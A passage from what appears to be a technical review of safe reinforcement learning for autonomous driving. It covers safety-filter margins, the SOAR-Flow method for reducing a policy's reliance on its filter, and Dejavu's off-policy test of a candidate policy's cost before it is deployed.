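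One reply is to add a margin. Li, Wang and colleagues show how large it has to be if the real barrier value falls short of the required value by at most $\bar\epsilon$ at each step:

$$h(x_t)\ge\rho^t h(x_0)-\frac{1-\rho^t}{1-\rho}\,\bar\epsilon.$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and an error of up to 5 centimetres per step, the barrier value can fall at most 0.5 metres below zero, so adding 0.5 metres to the required following distance covers the error. With $\rho=0.99$, the filter intervenes earlier, but the barrier value can fall up to 5 metres below zero, so the same guarantee requires a larger margin.

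The result assumes that the filter can always find an acceptable action, but in the cut-in example it cannot. The result covers only the moments when the filter runs, not the time between them. It also requires a known bound on the error, and no reasonable margin covers a pedestrian whom the sensors miss completely.

Another option is to estimate the model's parameters while driving. A vehicle could compare its predicted and actual motion and update its estimates of steering delay or grip. But ordinary driving reveals little about the limits of the tyres. If a car never brakes harder than 2 m/s², its data can't show whether 4 or 8 m/s² is available, and the safe distance depends on which it is. The three systems described here use fixed models, so their results don't show how well online estimation would work.

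The filter can also fall back on a cautious action when it is uncertain or finds no acceptable one. Stopping is often the best choice on an empty street but can be dangerous on a motorway. A backup controller like the one SOAR-Flow requires is a better fallback, because the filter confirms in advance that a safe continuation exists. However, the filter uses the same model for this check, so the fallback still needs a margin for the model's errors.

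### When a policy depends on its filter

A filter can prevent a policy from learning to drive safely. Suppose the example car heads straight for the parked vehicle during training, and the filter steers it around the vehicle every time. The recorded collision cost is zero, so the Lagrange multiplier falls. If the program credits the successful pass to the policy's own action, the policy learns that heading for the parked vehicle earns a good reward. The car may then crash the first time the filter fails.

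SOAR-Flow tries to prevent this. It starts with a policy that imitates recorded drives and improves it by reinforcement learning while the filter stays on. The policy proposes a nearby target point, the filter approves or corrects it, and a model predictive controller steers the vehicle towards the result. SOAR-Flow stores both the proposed and the corrected point, and credits the reward to the one the vehicle followed.

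When the filter makes a correction, training moves the policy's proposal towards the corrected point. This teaches the policy how to fix an action, but the real mistake may have come earlier, such as approaching a bend too fast. A second network therefore predicts how much the policy will need the filter in future:

$$P(s_t,a_t)=(1-\gamma_P)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}\gamma_P^{\ell}\,\iota_{t+\ell}\right],$$

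where $\iota$ is 1 at a step with a correction and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_P$ is a discount factor. $P$ lies between 0 and 1, and training penalises actions that raise it.

Copying the filter forever would also be a problem, because the filter looks only a short distance ahead and may choose slow or awkward routes. The weight $\lambda_F$ on both kinds of guidance therefore changes with the average prediction $\bar P$:

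$$\lambda_F\leftarrow\lambda_F+\eta\left(\bar P-\kappa\lambda_F\right),$$

within fixed bounds. For a constant $\bar P$ within those bounds, the weight settles at $\bar P/\kappa$, so it fades as the policy needs fewer corrections. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight doesn't enforce a cost limit. SOAR-Flow maximises reward and leaves the safety limits to the filter.

In MetaDrive, the filter corrected 3.33% of the imitation policy's actions. After the policy was trained further on reward alone, without SOAR-Flow's guidance, the filter corrected 37.11%. With corrections switched off, the share of trips completed without any safety cost fell from 70% to 42%. These results are consistent with dependence on the filter, but the reward-only version also lacked SOAR-Flow's method for keeping value estimates realistic, which may explain part of the decline.

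The full system needed corrections in 0.72% of actions, and it completed every test trip with zero cost when the corrections were switched off. Without the network that predicts future corrections, the correction rate was 1.98%, and without learning from the corrections it was 4.98%. The test used the same 20 scenarios as the online training, so these figures don't show how the policy drives on new roads.

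### SOAR-Flow on a real vehicle

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained and tested SOAR-Flow on an uncrewed ground vehicle with laser sensors, cameras and radar. A person first drove 24 demonstrations around obstacles. The policy then continued learning on the vehicle, with the filter on, in two layouts. One blocked a route from the demonstrations, and the other required a figure-of-eight path around two obstacles. A third layout, a right-angle bend with two obstacles, appeared only in the final test.

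The team ran 20 trials per method on each layout. A safe success meant arriving without a collision, a road departure or any other safety cost. For the learned policies, the team measured success with the filter's corrections switched off.

| Method | Safe successes, blocked route | Safe successes, figure of eight | Safe successes, new bend | Actions corrected, blocked route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
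| Fixed controller with barrier conditions | 100% | 95% | 85% | – |
| Imitation policy | 85% | 65% | 55% | 4.31% |
| Gaussian-DSAC, another learning method | 95% | 90% | 90% | 2.46% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0.68% |

SOAR-Flow's policy had no safety cost in any of the 40 trials on the first two layouts. This is better evidence than a count of driver interventions, but 20 trials without a safety cost on one layout are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. On the new bend, SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 trials and the fixed controller in 17. If the two were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 60% of the time.

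Barrier conditions don't guarantee safety on hardware. On the new bend, the fixed controller hit the second obstacle in at least one trial. Li, Wang and colleagues point to the need to leave enough clearance for the next obstacle, so short-sighted planning may have caused the collision, alone or together with errors in the model or sensors.

With corrections off, an MPC program still turned the policy's target points into steering and speed commands. The trials therefore show that the policy needed few corrections, but they do not show that it could control the vehicle alone.

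### Estimating a new policy's cost before it drives

A filter doesn't show whether a policy's average cost meets its limit. Letting the policy drive and recording the cost would show this, but it exposes people to the policy before anyone knows that it is safe. Dejavu, the method by Tangri and Calliess that the previous section compared with SPiDR, uses trips driven by an older policy, already known to meet the limit, to estimate what the cost would have been if the new policy had been driving.

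Suppose the older policy passes the parked vehicle closely in 20% of trips and widely in 80%, while the candidate would pass closely in 40% and widely in 60%. Each recorded close pass gets a weight of $0.4/0.2=2$, and each wide pass a weight of $0.6/0.8=0.75$. If 5% of close passes end in a crash and wide passes never do, the older policy crashes in 1% of trips. The weighted average of its crashes is $0.2\times0.05\times2=0.02$, which equals the candidate's crash rate.

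A real trip contains many actions, so the method multiplies the weights of all the actions so far. For each recorded trip it calculates

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},\ \rho_{\max}\right)c_t,$$

where $\pi$ is the older policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate, $H$ is the length of the recording and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest weight allowed. An extra term covers the cost that could follow after the recording ends.

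The simulator doesn't appear in this formula, so a poor simulator can't make the estimate wrong. It can only produce worse candidates, which are less likely to pass or will need more data to pass.

The product can become very large. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the older policy to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is about 131. The cap keeps such trips from dominating the estimate, but it makes the estimate too low whenever it takes effect, which can make an unsafe policy look safe. The guarantee therefore assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. A designer can partly check this from the data, because the average capped weight should then be 1. Training also keeps the candidate close to the older policy, so improvements come in small steps.

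The older policy must sometimes take the actions that the candidate prefers, with known probabilities. A conventional controller that always responds the same way to the same situation provides no data on alternatives. A human driver's choices vary, but nobody knows their exact probabilities. The natural source of data is therefore another learned policy that chooses its actions partly at random.

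This kind of estimate is still possible with a filter. If the same fixed filter runs with both policies, the designer can treat it as part of the vehicle and calculate the weights from the actions the policies propose. A successful test then applies only to the candidate with that filter.

### When the data are sufficient

The candidate policy may drive only if an upper confidence bound on its real cost return is at or below the limit. Dejavu updates this bound as trips arrive and can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't allow early stopping, because each check gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck.

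The method treats each trip as a bet that the candidate's cost is below the limit. It scales the result of a trip to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, scales the limit in the same way to $m$, and starts with a capital of 1. After each trip, it multiplies the capital by

$$1+\lambda(m-Y),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen before the trip's result is known. If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, these bets don't gain on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however many times someone looks. The candidate passes when the capital reaches that value.

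For example, suppose a crash ends the trip with a cost of 1, the limit is 0.02 and, for simplicity, every weight is 1. With a bet of 0.5, each trip without a crash multiplies the capital by 1.01, and a crash multiplies it by 0.51. At $\alpha=0.01875$, the capital has to reach 53.3, which takes 400 trips without a crash. One crash adds another 68 trips.

Tangri and Calliess derive a general lower bound on the average number of trips that a candidate needs to pass:

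$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ge2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\times\frac{\Gamma}{s}.$$

The slack $s$ is the difference between the limit and the candidate's average weighted cost, after allowing for the end of the recording. The headroom $\Gamma$ is the difference between the limit and the highest value a trip could have. If the headroom is 50 times the slack, the bound is $2\times3.98\times50\approx398$ trips. Highly variable results can raise the bound further.

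In the crash example, the ratio is 49 if the candidate never crashes. If it crashes in 1% of trips, the slack is half as large and the minimum rises from about 390 to 780 trips. If the weights are capped at 10 instead of 1, a single trip could have a value of 10, and even a candidate that never crashes needs about 4,000 trips. A cap of 1 is possible only if the two policies behave identically, so the figure of 400 trips is optimistic for any real change in driving.

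A test that runs the candidate policy for a number of trips fixed in advance would need 197 trips without a crash to show the same limit at the same error level. Dejavu therefore needs at least twice as much data, but it never uses an untested policy to drive.

### Dividing the error allowance

A company that keeps improving its policy will run many tests. If each test has a 2% chance of approving an unsafe candidate, the chance of at least one such error in 50 tests could be as high as 100%. Dejavu caps the total chance of error across all tests, however many there are. In the experiments the cap is 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The probability that any policy ever deployed exceeds the limit is therefore at most 10%.

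The method allots half of the 0.075 to the first deployed policy's tests, a sixth to the next policy's, a twelfth to the one after that, and so on. It splits each portion between the first test with that policy's data and any later tests on the same data. The split is even at the start, so the first policy's first test gets $0.075\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.01875$.

| Results so far | Allowance for the next test |
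|---|---|
| None | 0.0188 |
| First candidate passed | 0.0271 |
| First candidate refused | 0.0094 |
| First two candidates refused | 0.0031 |
| First refused, second passed | 0.0156 |

When a candidate policy passes, its test's allowed error probability carries over to the next test. This is valid because the guarantee limits the probability of deploying at least one unsafe policy. Approving a safe policy is not an error, and once an unsafe policy has been approved, further errors don't count because the guarantee has already failed.

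After a refusal, the next candidate can be tested on the same recorded trips. With a ratio of 50, the smaller allowance raises the minimum from 398 to 467 trips, so the second test may need only about 70 more. The guarantee holds only if the team does not use those trips, or the result of the failed test, to train or choose the next candidate. For example, a team loses the guarantee if it corrects its simulator with the recorded trips and then tests the new policy on them.

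### Three simulated tasks and the conditions on a road

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on the same two robot tasks and frozen lake task as SPiDR, none of which involves driving. They deliberately made the training simulators more optimistic than the simulator that stood in for the real environment, and ran each experiment with 20 random seeds.

Dejavu stayed within its allowed rate of unsafe deployments on all three tasks. An older deployment test, HCPI, was also safe, but its policies hardly improved. CPO, trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% guarantee, so its main support is the proof.

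Dejavu could use up to ten million "real" steps on each of the two robot tasks. At ten steps per second, that is about 278 hours of driving, which a small fleet could collect in days. Stricter limits require much more driving. Under the same favourable assumptions, even a candidate that never crashes needs about 8,000 trips to show that it meets a limit of one crash per 1,000 trips, and about 8 million for a limit of one per million.

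The method also needs an initial policy that already meets the limit. The designer can verify this from the policy's own trips, but then the policy has to drive before anyone knows it is safe. A safety driver could make those trips less dangerous, although whenever the driver takes over, the designer can't observe the cost that would have followed.

The proof treats recorded trips as independent samples from the same conditions. Trips by one car on one rainy evening share the weather, the traffic and any fault in the car's sensors, so 400 of them may contain far less information than 400 independent trips. Spreading the trips over many cars, routes and days would reduce the problem.

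A candidate that passes on summer data may exceed its limit on ice, and a software update in other vehicles could change the traffic around it. Tangri and Calliess list changing conditions and continuous operation without separate episodes as open problems. Until someone solves them, a designer would have to restrict each approval to the conditions in the data and repeat the test when those conditions change.
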